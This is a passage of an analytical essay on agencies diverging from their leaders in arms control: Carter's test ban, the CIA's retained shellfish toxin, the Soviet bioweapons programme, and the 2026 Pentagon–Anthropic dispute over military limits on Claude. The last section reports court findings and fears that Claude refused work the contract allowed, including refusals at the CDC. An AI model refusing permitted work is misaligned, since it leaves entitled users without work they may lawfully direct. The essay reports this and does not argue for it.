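The experts were partly answering different questions. Bradbury and his colleagues asked whether existing weapons would keep working if nobody tried to improve them, while Agnew and Batzel ran laboratories whose main job was to improve weapons. The two sides disagreed little about whether existing weapons would keep working. In April 1978 Agnew wrote to Congressman Jack Kemp that the stockpile could last at least ten years, twice the length of the ban he opposed in June, given "ample money, no restrictions on materials, and adequate non-nuclear testing". The FAS newsletter reported that summer that Agnew had told Kemp his most important reason for testing was to keep the ability to design weapons.

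Carter could not check the technical claims himself, because the data were secret and the ban would have stopped the experiments that might have settled the argument. No one had warned him early, either. When the British prime minister, James Callaghan, asked him about stockpile tests some time before the May meeting, Carter replied, "This question has not been brought to me," according to the American record of the conversation.

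He also had to think about the Senate. At a hearing, two serving directors who said they could not vouch for the weapons could have more influence than Bradbury and Garwin, even if Bradbury and Garwin were right about the physics. The laboratories had influence over the Chiefs as well. Michael May, a former director of Livermore, told the Federation that the Chiefs had been ready to accept a complete ban and that the laboratory had felt obliged to warn them it would resist one. The Chiefs' papers show that they opposed a ban as early as March 1977, so if they were ever ready to accept one, they were not ready for long.

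### From verification to reliability

In Kennedy's time, the main public objection to a comprehensive ban was that the Soviets would cheat. *Banning nuclear tests*, a 1978 article by Kincade, lists the shift in objections from verification to reliability among the reasons Carter's talks had stalled. Seismic detection had improved, and Moscow was agreeing to stations and inspections, though Jones still raised both objections at the May meeting.

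Soviet concessions could reduce the fear of cheating but not the concern about the condition of American warheads. Only allowing tests or shortening the treaty could meet that objection, and a shorter treaty made verification harder. The State Department had warned in May that the Soviets might refuse to host seismic stations for only three years. In November 1978 the Soviets accepted the network of ten stations, but said they would not commit to elaborate verification if the United States meant to resume testing. According to Neidle, they suspected the Americans of planning to spend three years learning how to monitor Soviet tests and then resume their own.

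The Chiefs also doubted that a ban would do what Carter wanted. Their acting chairman wrote that countries decide whether to build nuclear weapons according to their vital interests, whatever treaties exist, and he asked for a new study. Warnke refused, partly because he thought it improper for a study to question the president's judgement. The Chiefs' doubt was reasonable, because a country can build a simple bomb without testing it, as Kerr told Congress, though it would be less confident that the bomb would work.

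### The agencies or SALT II?

Neidle and the historian Raymond Garthoff, both former officials, wrote the standard account in the 1980s. They argued that Carter weakened the treaty to appease the Energy Department and the Chiefs, and that each change set the talks back. Leonard's documents support most of this, but they also show that one decision was Carter's own.

In July 1978 Carter's political advisers warned him that a Senate fight over the test ban would damage SALT II. Carter replied that SALT was more important and that the ban would not go to the Senate first "under any circumstances". On 2 September Vance and Warnke told him that they might be able to finish the test ban that month and withhold it from the Senate until after SALT II. Harold Brown, Schlesinger and Brzezinski objected that a finished text would start the fight in Congress at once. Carter sided with them on the timing.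 On 25 September he let his negotiators propose a three-year ban so that the talks could continue, and soon afterwards he and the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, agreed to finish SALT II first. Carter had not given up on the test ban, and Burr quotes him as inclined to conclude it "simultaneously with SALT II".

Carter therefore wanted a test ban, but not as much as he wanted SALT II. The agencies were still partly responsible, because they were one reason the two treaties competed. Jerry Rafshoon, his communications director, had warned him that he would go to the Senate with "divided voices in your administration". If the Chiefs and the laboratories had supported the ban, it would have been less of a threat to SALT II, although many senators distrusted any agreement with Moscow. McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's former national security adviser, wrote that winter that Carter had "looked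 around his own government and pulled back". That seems fair, since the agencies made the treaty worse and delay more attractive, but the decision to delay was Carter's.

Brzezinski chaired the committee that prepared Carter's choices, and he later wrote that he had done what he could to steer it towards proposals that preserved a minimum number of tests. Carter was suspicious, and when he approved Brzezinski's plan for extra stockpile tests in March 1979, he added, "Do not subvert CTB", meaning the comprehensive test ban. But Carter could also undermine the talks himself. In January 1979 he secretly offered to help China move its nuclear tests underground, apparently without consulting the State Department. Vance thought the offer was inconsistent with a test ban, and Carter later cut it back.

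Signing a test ban in 1978 might have had some effect even without the Senate's approval, since the United States and the Soviet Union were already observing an unratified 1974 treaty that capped underground tests at 150 kilotons. By 1979 the chance of signing one was fading. The Soviets wanted ten seismic stations on British territory, and Margaret Thatcher, the new prime minister, would accept only one. She already doubted that a ban could be verified, and in June Alexander Haig, the American general who commanded NATO's forces, told her that Britain would be naive to join one. Herbert York, by then the chief American negotiator, wrote that Kerr had also worked with opponents of a ban in the British defence ministry. Also in June, Carter gave Brezhnev a handwritten note proposing a test ban "with or without Britain", according to a footnote to the record of their meeting. The talks never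 recovered from the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December.

### The arms sales talks

Carter's talks on limiting sales of conventional weapons ended more abruptly. American and Soviet diplomats held four rounds between December 1977 and December 1978. Leslie Gelb of the State Department led the American side, which wanted to begin with Latin America and sub-Saharan Africa. Before the last round, in Mexico City, the Soviets asked to also discuss East Asia and the Persian Gulf region, which would have brought in China, South Korea and Iran. Brzezinski was about to finish establishing diplomatic relations with China. Gelb thought his delegation should at least hear the Soviet proposal, but Carter sided with Brzezinski, and the delegation had orders not to discuss those regions. The round failed, and the two governments never held another.

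Gelb's delegation lost its room to negotiate because Carter had decided that relations with China mattered more, not because an agency defied him. The Soviets share some of the blame, since they had chosen regions where they could expect the Americans to be uncomfortable.

### The treaty of 1996

President Bill Clinton faced the reliability argument again in the 1990s. The United States had stopped testing in 1992, and in August 1995 Clinton decided to seek a ban on nuclear explosions of any size. In return, he offered the laboratories a large programme called stockpile stewardship, under which they would inspect ageing warheads, simulate explosions on powerful computers and study the physics with experiments, including a giant laser at Livermore. Vance had proposed a smaller version in June 1978, with computer simulation and better quality control. By 1999 stewardship cost about $4.5 billion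 a year. Clinton also promised to consider leaving the treaty if his officials could no longer certify a weapon essential to deterrence.

Diplomats completed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, and Clinton signed it that September. Unlike Carter's final version, it had no expiry date. The Joint Chiefs endorsed it, but the laboratory directors were more cautious when they testified to the Senate Armed Services Committee on 7 October 1999. John Browne of Los Alamos was confident that stewardship could work with full and steady support, but worried that it was not getting enough. Bruce Tarter of Livermore thought stewardship had a good chance of success but would not guarantee it. Paul Robinson of Sandia, the laboratory that engineers the non-nuclear parts of warheads, said that giving up tests meant living with uncertainty. Burr calls the laboratories' support lukewarm at best.

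The three directors' caution helped the treaty's opponents, but it probably did not decide the result, because warmer testimony could hardly have won the 19 extra votes the treaty needed. Republican senators, led by Jesse Helms, forced a vote before Clinton had made a serious case for the treaty. Six former defence secretaries, including Schlesinger, Donald Rumsfeld and Melvin Laird, had written to the Senate against it. On 13 October 1999 the treaty received 48 votes in favour, only four of them from Republicans, and 51 against. Ratification needed 67.

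The treaty cannot take effect until 44 named countries ratify it, including the United States. Mallin (2017) noted in *The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Negotiations* that the treaty was still not in force more than 20 years after diplomats finished it. The laboratories kept the stewardship programme.

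## Biological weapons that agencies kept after they were banned

Some officials secretly kept biological weapons after their government had given them up, whereas the opponents of a test ban had argued with their presidents, mostly before the decision. In November 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons and ordered the American stock destroyed, but a few CIA scientists kept a small store of poison until 1975. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then built a huge secret programme. Unlike the CIA scientists' breach, Soviet leaders approved this one, at least at first.

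### Nixon's decision

In May 1969 Nixon ordered the first full review of chemical and biological weapons policy in more than 15 years. Melvin Laird, the defence secretary, asked for views from across the Pentagon and wanted the government to consider the two kinds of weapon separately, according to the Office of the Historian's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*. The Joint Chiefs wanted to keep the ability to wage biological warfare, but Laird recommended giving it up. James Leonard, who led the American delegation at the Geneva disarmament talks, later testified that Laird's memo "essentially became the decision". Unusually, the defence secretary had proposed the limit himself, and Nixon could adopt it without a Senate vote.

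Nixon announced the decision on 25 November, and the National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969) went to the director of the CIA as well as to Laird. It did not make clear whether the ban covered toxins, which are poisons that living things produce but are not themselves alive. On 14 February 1970 Nixon extended the ban to toxins, including synthetic ones. A second memorandum followed six days later and also went to the CIA director. Laboratories could keep small amounts for defensive research.

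The Pentagon passed the orders down in writing. Laird assigned responsibilities in December 1969. On 9 January 1970 the six laboratories at Fort Detrick, the Army's biological warfare centre in Maryland, received orders to list their biological agents. The Army added toxins to the list on 17 February and finished destroying the stockpile in 1972, at a cost of $15 million.

No written order has been found at the CIA. Richard Helms, then its director, and Thomas Karamessines, who ran its covert operations, testified that they had agreed to end the programme and had told Sidney Gottlieb, the head of the Technical Services Division, to end it. Karamessines recalled Gottlieb reporting that he had done so.

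### The toxin in the storeroom

On 20 May 1975, CIA staff searching a little-used vault in Washington found about 11 grams of shellfish toxin and 8 milligrams of cobra venom. William Colby, the agency's director since 1973, informed the White House and Congress. That September, Frank Church's Senate committee held three days of public hearings, published as the first volume of its *Intelligence Activities* (1976). Church said he understood that the 11 grams were about a third of all the shellfish toxin ever produced. Colby agreed that the CIA could not have needed so much.

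The toxin came from a joint project that the CIA and the Army had run at Fort Detrick since 1952. By the late 1960s the CIA was paying about $75,000 a year, mostly to maintain a stockpile there. Nathan Gordon, a chemist who headed a branch under Gottlieb, testified that he had learned of Nixon's decision from a newspaper. In February 1970 he drafted a memo to Helms for Karamessines to sign. It offered the option of moving the CIA's stock to a private laboratory in Baltimore. Gottlieb decided not to send the memo, and Gordon told Fort Detrick that the CIA was leaving the project.

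Some days later, by Gordon's account, someone at Fort Detrick called Gordon and offered him the shellfish toxin. He thought the caller was Charles Senseney, an Army project officer, but Senseney testified that he had dealt only with hardware and had not given the CIA any toxin. Gordon and two colleagues accepted the offer, put the containers in a freezer and did not tell their superiors.

Gordon said he thought this was allowed because he and his colleagues regarded the toxin as a chemical and believed that Nixon's orders applied only to the Defense Department. The first reason is weak because the February announcement covered toxins regardless of how they were made. Gordon's own draft memo had also listed shellfish poison among the stocks at risk from Nixon's orders, and he conceded that his group had "rethought" the matter after the telephone call.

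Gordon's second reason was a little better. The announcements he had read referred to military programmes, and Nixon had asked only the defence secretary for a disposal plan. Senator Robert Morgan found no sign that anyone had sent the CIA disposal instructions, and he thought the fault lay higher up. But Helms said the order "certainly" applied to the CIA, and Gordon had not asked Gottlieb or a lawyer, so he and his colleagues had in effect exempted themselves.

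Sayre Stevens, who led the CIA's internal inquiry, thought the scientists kept the toxin because it had been so hard to extract that they "could not bear to have it destroyed". Gordon said he had wanted to preserve a "potential capability" in case the CIA ever needed one. Nobody used the toxin for research in the five years it sat in the freezer.

The witnesses disagreed about whether Gordon had disobeyed an order from his superiors. He testified that he had never received an order to destroy anything. Colby reported that the retired branch chief, evidently Gordon, had told investigators in June that he moved the toxin first and then passed on an instruction to destroy the CIA's materials, without including the toxin. Gottlieb could have helped settle this, but he does not appear on the list of witnesses.

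No one explained the quantity either. The CIA's records showed about five grams at Fort Detrick, and the Army's inventory of 17 February showed between two and three, which together are still less than 11 grams. Robert Andrews, a Pentagon lawyer, noticed that both containers carried the number of an account for CIA-funded work, and inferred that all the toxin belonged to the agency. He suspected that it had left Fort Detrick on 16 February, a day before the Army's count. If Gordon was right that it left later, the Army failed to list toxin that was still in its building.

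A secret order from above is another possible explanation. Stevens found no evidence of one, but the agency he was investigating wrote little down and had destroyed the records of its drug-testing programme in 1973. The neglect of the toxin also counts against this explanation, because a president or director who wanted a secret reserve would presumably have made sure that somebody senior knew where it was.

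The vault also held other poisons. TIME's *The Exotic Arsenal* counted eight other lethal substances on the CIA's inventory and 27 that could incapacitate people. TIME's *Of Dart Guns and Poisons* reported that officials considered some of these exempt because nobody had intended them as general weapons of war. Colby said that whether keeping them broke Nixon's order was a technical question.

The scientists had violated Nixon's order since 1970, but the Biological Weapons Convention bound the United States only from March 1975 and gave it until the end of that year to destroy its stocks. Colby's staff found the toxin before that deadline. Church therefore overstated the violation when he said in his opening statement that the United States had also broken an international commitment for five years.

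### Secrecy and spoken orders

Only two or three CIA officers at a time were cleared to know about the work at Fort Detrick. Helms said he would not normally have revealed such an activity to the National Security Council group that studied the ban, and he could not recall telling Nixon or Henry Kissinger about it. The staff who prepared the decision therefore had no reason to write instructions for a CIA stockpile. Gordon noted in his draft memo that the stockpile was also missing from Fort Detrick's list. The Army's written procedure was thorough, but it could not account for material left unlisted because of the CIA's secrecy.

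Helms defended spoken orders, saying that a secret organisation would "come to a resounding halt" if it had to put everything in writing. He trusted Karamessines and Gottlieb so completely that an oral agreement with them was as good as "letters of blood". But Gordon, three levels below Karamessines, said he would probably have decided differently if his superiors had shown him Nixon's February memorandum. He said this five years later, when it was easy to say, but a written order would at least have removed the excuse and shown who had received it.

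Nixon's order did not need to be secret, since he had announced it publicly. James Leonard suggested that in such cases the president's order should be sent unclassified to the middle ranks, and that each official should certify that his office had complied. He had heard that the Pentagon did something similar for the ABM Treaty.

Nobody checked afterwards whether the toxins had been destroyed. Gordon never took an inventory of the storeroom. When Church asked Helms who had told him that the toxins were gone, Helms replied that he had "read about it in the newspapers", among other sources. In January 1973 a committee of the National Security Council told Nixon that the disposal of biological weapons was virtually complete.

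Secrecy makes the principal-agent problem especially severe here, because fewer people can notice a breach. Colby found the toxin only because he had repeatedly told employees to report questionable activities and, in April 1975, an officer outside the project mentioned the link with Fort Detrick. Even then, the first people Stevens asked played down a 1963 report in which the CIA's inspector general had described the programme.

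The CIA let the Army destroy most of its stock, which gives some support to Helms's claim that the affair was an aberration. But Helms had wrongly believed for five years that the CIA had destroyed everything, so his word is poor evidence about what else its employees may have kept.

### The Soviet programme

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in April 1972, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but provides no inspectors. In the mid-1970s the Soviet Union began building Biopreparat, a network of research institutes that posed as a civilian organisation. Members of the Politburo and the Central Committee made the main decisions together with the General Staff, and the commission that supervised all Soviet weapons production oversaw the work. In these years, violating the convention was state policy, and Soviet agencies carried it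 out.

Outsiders' early knowledge came mostly from defectors and former employees, who knew the laboratories well. But even Biopreparat's managers lacked the clearance to follow decisions at the top, so their accounts of who ordered what are less reliable.

The United States had spread false information about its own biological weapons work, which might excuse the Soviet leaders for violating the ban. Milton Leitenberg, a historian of the Soviet programme, rejected this explanation in his testimony to the US House of Representatives, *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014). He had interviewed former Soviet officials and scientists, and had seen Central Committee papers that never mentioned the deception. The interviews are the better evidence, because the papers begin in 1986, long after the Soviet Union started violating the ban.

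In 1979 an anthrax epidemic broke out in Sverdlovsk, just downwind of a military biological facility. Soviet officials blamed natural causes such as tainted meat, and were still defending that story when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in October 1989.

### What Gorbachev knew

*Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) includes papers collected by Vitaly Katayev, a Central Committee official. They show that the defence ministry blocked a small attempt at openness within a week. On 5 January 1990, when Mikhail Gorbachev had led the Soviet Union for more than four years, the foreign ministry circulated a draft resolution to 15 people. It proposed telling the West that the Sverdlovsk accident was under investigation and exchanging some information with the United States. Five days later Dmitri Yazov, the defence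 minister, objected that there had been no accident and that an exchange would contradict every earlier Soviet denial. The next day a deputy foreign minister withdrew the passage, calling it "unfortunate ambiguous wording".

On 14 May the American and British ambassadors delivered a joint protest. Leitenberg dates the protest to mid-March, but Hoffman's date of 14 May fits better with a letter that Lev Zaikov, the Politburo member for military industry, wrote to Gorbachev on 15 May. Gorbachev had asked for an explanation, and Zaikov gave him a very selective history of the programme. Hoffman concludes that Soviet officials were lying to their own president as well as to foreigners.

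It is harder to say how much Gorbachev already knew. Hoffman calls his earlier role unclear. Ken Alibek, a deputy director of Biopreparat who defected in 1992, said that Gorbachev approved a five-year plan for the programme in the mid-1980s, although his account has the weakness common to those of Biopreparat's managers. Leitenberg and Zilinskas (2012), in *The Soviet biological weapons program*, argue that Gorbachev tried to end the programme, and that the United States and Britain never got clear evidence that he succeeded. All three accounts could be right if he approved the programme early and turned against it later.

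It is hard to argue that Gorbachev didn't know about the biological weapons program after the spring of 1990. President George H. W. Bush raised it with him privately at Camp David on 2 June. At the end of July, officials met in Zaikov's office to draft an answer for the Americans. Eduard Shevardnadze, the foreign minister, delivered it to the US secretary of state, James Baker, on 1 August: "We have no biological weapons." The military had resisted disclosure, and now the foreign ministry was lying on its behalf. Shevardnadze later hinted in his memoirs that he had been dishonest.

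There is stronger evidence that Boris Yeltsin was at odds with his military. In 1992, as president of Russia, he admitted that the programme had existed and ordered an end to it. His government also agreed to let American and British experts visit suspected sites. They saw some of the civilian institutes, but the military's own laboratories were still off limits when Yeltsin left office in 1999. The officers in charge could defeat his order without openly opposing it, by delaying the visits until he was gone.

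### What a foreign inspector could tell

A state is responsible for violating a treaty whether the state itself chose to cheat or one of its agencies defied its leader. The two cases differ in what the leader wanted and knew.

| Case | What the leader wanted | Who kept the weapons or the secret | What the government told others |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIA toxin, 1970 to 1975 | Destruction | Three scientists | That it was destroying its stocks, which its leaders believed |
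| Soviet Union, 1970s | A secret programme | The leadership and the military | That it was complying, which its leaders knew was false |
| Soviet Union, 1990 | Disputed | Defence and industry officials, with the foreign ministry's help | That it had no such weapons, which the foreign minister had reason to know was false |
| Russia, from 1992 | An end to the programme | Probably the military, behind closed laboratories | That it had stopped, which nobody could confirm |

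Suppose a Soviet inspector had entered the CIA's storeroom in 1974. He would have found a banned poison in a locked vault, with code numbers on the containers and dart guns to deliver it. Nixon would have denied knowing about it. The inspector could reasonably have concluded that the United States was cheating on its promise and that Nixon was lying, but he would have been wrong about Nixon. An inspector can't tell from a denial alone whether a leader is lying or has been misled. He might be able to tell from internal documents, but a secretive agency may never write them, and no government is likely to show them to a foreign inspector.

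The size of a programme is a better clue to whether a country's leaders approved it. Three scientists can hide a few jars in a freezer, but nobody could build and staff a network of institutes for 15 years without money and approval from the top. Size is a weaker clue when a leader inherited the programme, as Gorbachev did.

A government's behaviour after exposure also helps outsiders judge whether its leaders intended the violation. Colby told Congress about the toxin, and his officials answered questions about it in public. The Soviet government negotiated for months before it let American and British experts in, and they left in January 1991 more suspicious than before. But a leader who has lost control of his generals may cover for them, because admitting the truth would reveal his weakness. James Leonard did not expect the CIA affair to discourage other governments from making new agreements,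 since they would see that America's leaders had not intended it. But he thought they would be slower to accept American assurances in place of detailed rules for oversight.

A foreign government that suspects deliberate cheating may threaten to leave the treaty. If it thinks the leader has been deceived, it does better to show him the evidence privately, as the American and British ambassadors did with Gorbachev in 1990. This gave Gorbachev a reason to ask questions, but he put them to Zaikov, who was responsible for the industry the ambassadors had accused.

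## The Pentagon, the NSA and limits on military use of AI

In early 2026 the Pentagon banned the AI company Anthropic from its supply chain, after Anthropic refused to let the military use its model, Claude, for lethal autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. President Donald Trump took the Pentagon's side and told the federal government to stop using Claude. The case shows which limits the Pentagon would not accept, and how the National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon's electronic intelligence service, kept using Anthropic's technology after the ban. Because the limits came from a supplier rather than the president, the case is not evidence that an agency can defeat its own president's safety pledge, as the Russian military probably did with Boris Yeltsin's order on biological weapons.

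### The Pentagon's own rules

The Pentagon's rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which it issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The directive covers weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Their design must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define what level is appropriate or require a person to approve each attack.

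Most new autonomous weapons need senior approval before development and again before they enter service. Two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs carry out each review. The deputy secretary of defense can waive these reviews for an urgent military need, though the weapon still needs a legal review. Some defensive weapons that intercept incoming attacks under human supervision are exempt, and the Pentagon directive that requires the reviews does not cover cyber operations.

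The directive is department policy, so the secretary of defense can rewrite it without a vote in Congress, although he has to report any change within 30 days. The 2023 version was still in force in February 2026, when OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon cited it.

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of defense, issued an AI strategy memorandum that ranked the risk of moving too slowly above the risk of "imperfect alignment", where alignment means getting a model to do what its developers and users intend. Hegseth had a point, since a military that waits for perfectly reliable models will never use any. But a general preference for speed is a poor guide to using models that identify targets, because their mistakes can kill civilians, not just waste money as a mistake in ordering spare parts would.

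The memorandum also directed officials to include an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. Directive 3000.09 stayed in place, but suppliers could no longer add their own limits.

### From 25 pages to two restrictions

Anthropic already had such limits in its terms. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of the dispute. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting it a top secret clearance, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million. Throughout this period, Anthropic's terms of use for the military prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, and the Pentagon did not treat these terms as a security risk.

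In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing a wider deployment, and the Pentagon asked the company to accept all lawful uses. Senior officials later complained that Anthropic had given them 25 pages of restrictions, according to *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it*, a New York Times report republished by The Philadelphia Inquirer. Over several months Anthropic dropped all but two of the restrictions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that surveillance law had not kept up with AI. He offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it preferred.

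Amodei met Hegseth at the Pentagon on 24 February. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but he said Raytheon did not tell the military how to use its missiles. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for companies whose products might let someone sabotage government systems. Alternatively, he might treat Claude as essential to the military and use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply it without restrictions.

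Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and said that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. Amodei (2026) pointed out in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the formal letter was narrower, applying only to work done directly under Pentagon contracts.

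Negotiations continued after Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. On 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei a new draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here," though he had signed a memo calling Anthropic an unacceptable threat two days earlier. The email suggests that Michael wanted the contract terms more than he feared sabotage. He was less forgiving by May, when a reporter asked whether Anthropic could do anything to return to favour and he replied, "not at the Department of War".

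### OpenAI's replacement contract

OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the ban. According to the extracts OpenAI published, the Pentagon may use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes, but the models may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. OpenAI also kept control of its safety software, assigned security-cleared employees to the work, and provided the models only through the cloud, which it said would keep them from running on weapons.

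The weapons clause is weaker than the restriction Anthropic wanted because it prohibits only what other rules already prohibit, and the Pentagon writes the most important of those rules. OpenAI argued that the contract would hold the Pentagon to the rules as they stood in February 2026, even if they later changed. The published text cites the 2023 directive by date for its testing requirements but gives no date for the rules on human control, so OpenAI's reading is open to dispute.

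Amodei told his staff that the safeguards in OpenAI's contract were "safety theater", though as a competitor he was not a neutral judge. OpenAI amended the contract a few days later after public criticism. The new terms prohibited intentional surveillance of Americans, including with personal data bought from companies, and barred the NSA and similar agencies from using the models without a further agreement.

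The Pentagon had thus accepted a surveillance limit from OpenAI that resembled one it had refused from Anthropic. OpenAI had first agreed to allow use for all lawful purposes, so officials could present the limit as their own understanding of the law. They may also have disliked Anthropic by then. Either way, they objected to more than the content of Anthropic's limit.

### The case for leaving it to elected government

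The Pentagon's main argument is that elected officials should decide what the military may do. Congress passes the laws that govern the military and an elected president commands it, while nobody elected Amodei. If suppliers can add their own rules, what the military may do will depend on which company it buys from, and a company with different politics could forbid the military to use its model to help defend an ally.

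Pentagon officials also said they did not want to do what Anthropic feared. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell as saying the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. If he was right, Anthropic was asking for a promise that the law had already made unnecessary. It also wanted a say in interpreting that promise.

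Another practical objection was that a commander under attack cannot wait for a supplier to decide whether to grant an exception. Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get one. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) stressed the uncertainty that results when the supplier of a critical system keeps control over lawful military uses. Thayer, a senior fellow at the America First Policy Institute, also filed a court brief supporting the government.

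Hegseth's comparison with Raytheon is less convincing. A missile has one job, which its maker has tested it for, whereas Claude can do many jobs and its maker was warning that it could not yet do this one reliably.

### The case for limits in contracts

Anthropic's side can accept that elected officials should set the limits on military AI and still point out that they have set few. No federal statute bans autonomous weapons. Directive 3000.09 restricts them, but the Pentagon can waive the reviews it requires or rewrite the directive. A supplier that agrees to any lawful use therefore also agrees to whatever the Pentagon's rules permit later.

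Surveillance law has a different gap. The government generally needs a warrant to make a phone company hand over a detailed history of someone's movements, but agencies have bought similar records from data brokers without one. This did less harm when people had to do the analysis. If an analyst needed an hour to profile one person from purchased records, profiling 330 million Americans would keep about 165,000 analysts busy for a year. A model could do most of that work for the cost of the computing. Every step of collecting and combining the records might be lawful, and the result could still amount to mass surveillance.

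Contracts can fill such gaps faster than Congress can. According to George Washington University's *Media Tip Sheet* (2026), contracts between the Pentagon and technology companies increasingly set the rules for military AI. But they are a weak safeguard. A contract restricts the Pentagon's use of only one company's product, and the Pentagon had other suppliers. Once Anthropic had delivered the model, it could not see what the military asked Claude to do or block a prohibited use. Its restrictions would have depended largely on the Pentagon's willingness to obey them, so it is hard to call them a veto over military operations.

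The democratic argument is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from another supplier, and Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) accepted that the Pentagon could do so. But the argument does not by itself justify labelling Anthropic a security threat, which is what Anthropic challenged in court.

### Two courts disagree

Hegseth had used two laws, so Anthropic had to bring two cases.

| | California case | Washington case |
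|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, on military procurement | Section 4713, on federal procurement |
| Whose sabotage counts | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Early ruling | Judge blocked the ban on 26 March | Court left the designation in force on 8 April |
| Main ruling | Unlawful, 27 August | Lawful, 25 September, by two votes to one |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish Anthropic's public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |

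In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government's whole rationale came from a four-page memo in which Michael warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. But the evidence showed that Anthropic had no access to a model after delivering it. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic, partly because of the company's statements to the press.

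In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit majority worried more about what Anthropic might do to its models before delivering them. Anthropic trains its models to refuse some tasks, and the majority noted that the company's restrictions had stopped government users more than once. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse work the contract allowed (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

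The two courts described some of the same events differently. Katsas cited a dispute over whether the contract allowed the military to use Claude in an overseas operation. Lin found only that an unnamed Anthropic executive had made a comment to a contractor, and that Amodei had then told the Pentagon he had no objection. She also found that refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had come from the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and that Anthropic had helped fix the problem.

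Katsas's concern is still reasonable, because testers might miss a refusal that appears only in rare situations. But it applies to any company that trains a model to refuse some requests, so it does not explain why the Pentagon singled out Anthropic. The public quarrel explains that better, although it began with the contract dispute.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed as ongoing in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed three major rulings in favour of the executive since 2018. Until it does, the Washington ruling lets the Pentagon keep its ban. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures could cost it several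 billion dollars in revenue in 2026, a risk that other suppliers have reason to consider.

### The NSA keeps Mythos

Most civilian agencies obeyed Trump's order within days. The Pentagon's chief information officer sent a memo giving the armed forces 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*. By August, officials said almost all military systems that had used Claude had switched to other models. The military had also stopped using Anthropic's tools in Maven, a system that helps choose targets for airstrikes.

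The NSA was an exception. On 7 April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Twelve days later Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported, citing two sources, that the NSA was using it despite the ban. Senior NSA officials argued that finding and repairing weaknesses in the Pentagon's own networks would be much harder without Mythos. The agency was also testing whether the model could break into well-protected foreign networks. A senior official who had recently left the government told the Times that giving it up would have been "unilateral disarmament".

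Officials described the NSA's use of Mythos as "experimental", but the work included looking for weaknesses in the networks of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. Nixon's ban on biological weapons had also allowed some research, but only for defence and with small amounts of material. Limiting Mythos to defence is harder, because an agency that finds a flaw in widely used software can repair it at home or exploit it abroad.

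The NSA did not defy the ban, since someone allowed it to continue. It is also unclear whether its arguments were decisive. Senior White House officials met Amodei on 17 April to discuss working together on Mythos, and other agencies were preparing to use it. Trump's advisers may have wanted the model for their own reasons. The White House could also take access away, as *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported in June.

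### The Air Force tells contractors to wait

The Air Force's handling of the ban looks more like confusion than resistance. In mid-July it told contractors to remove Anthropic's products by 1 September, almost a month before the Pentagon's target. Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) traced the demand to the Air Force Research Laboratory. Mayer Brown's *DoW’s Anthropic Ban Goes Live* (2026), a law firm's note to contractors, warned that even offices within the same agency were asking companies to certify different things.

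About a month later the Air Force told contractors to "stand by". They did not have to remove Anthropic's products for the time being, and the instructions might change again with the court cases. A Pentagon official said that the pause was temporary and that the order to remove Anthropic was absolute. Removing Claude was difficult because contractors had built it into many of their products, and the courts had not yet ruled on whether the ban was legal. These two facts explain the delay better than opposition within the Air Force, for which there is no direct evidence.

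### What a safety limit would face

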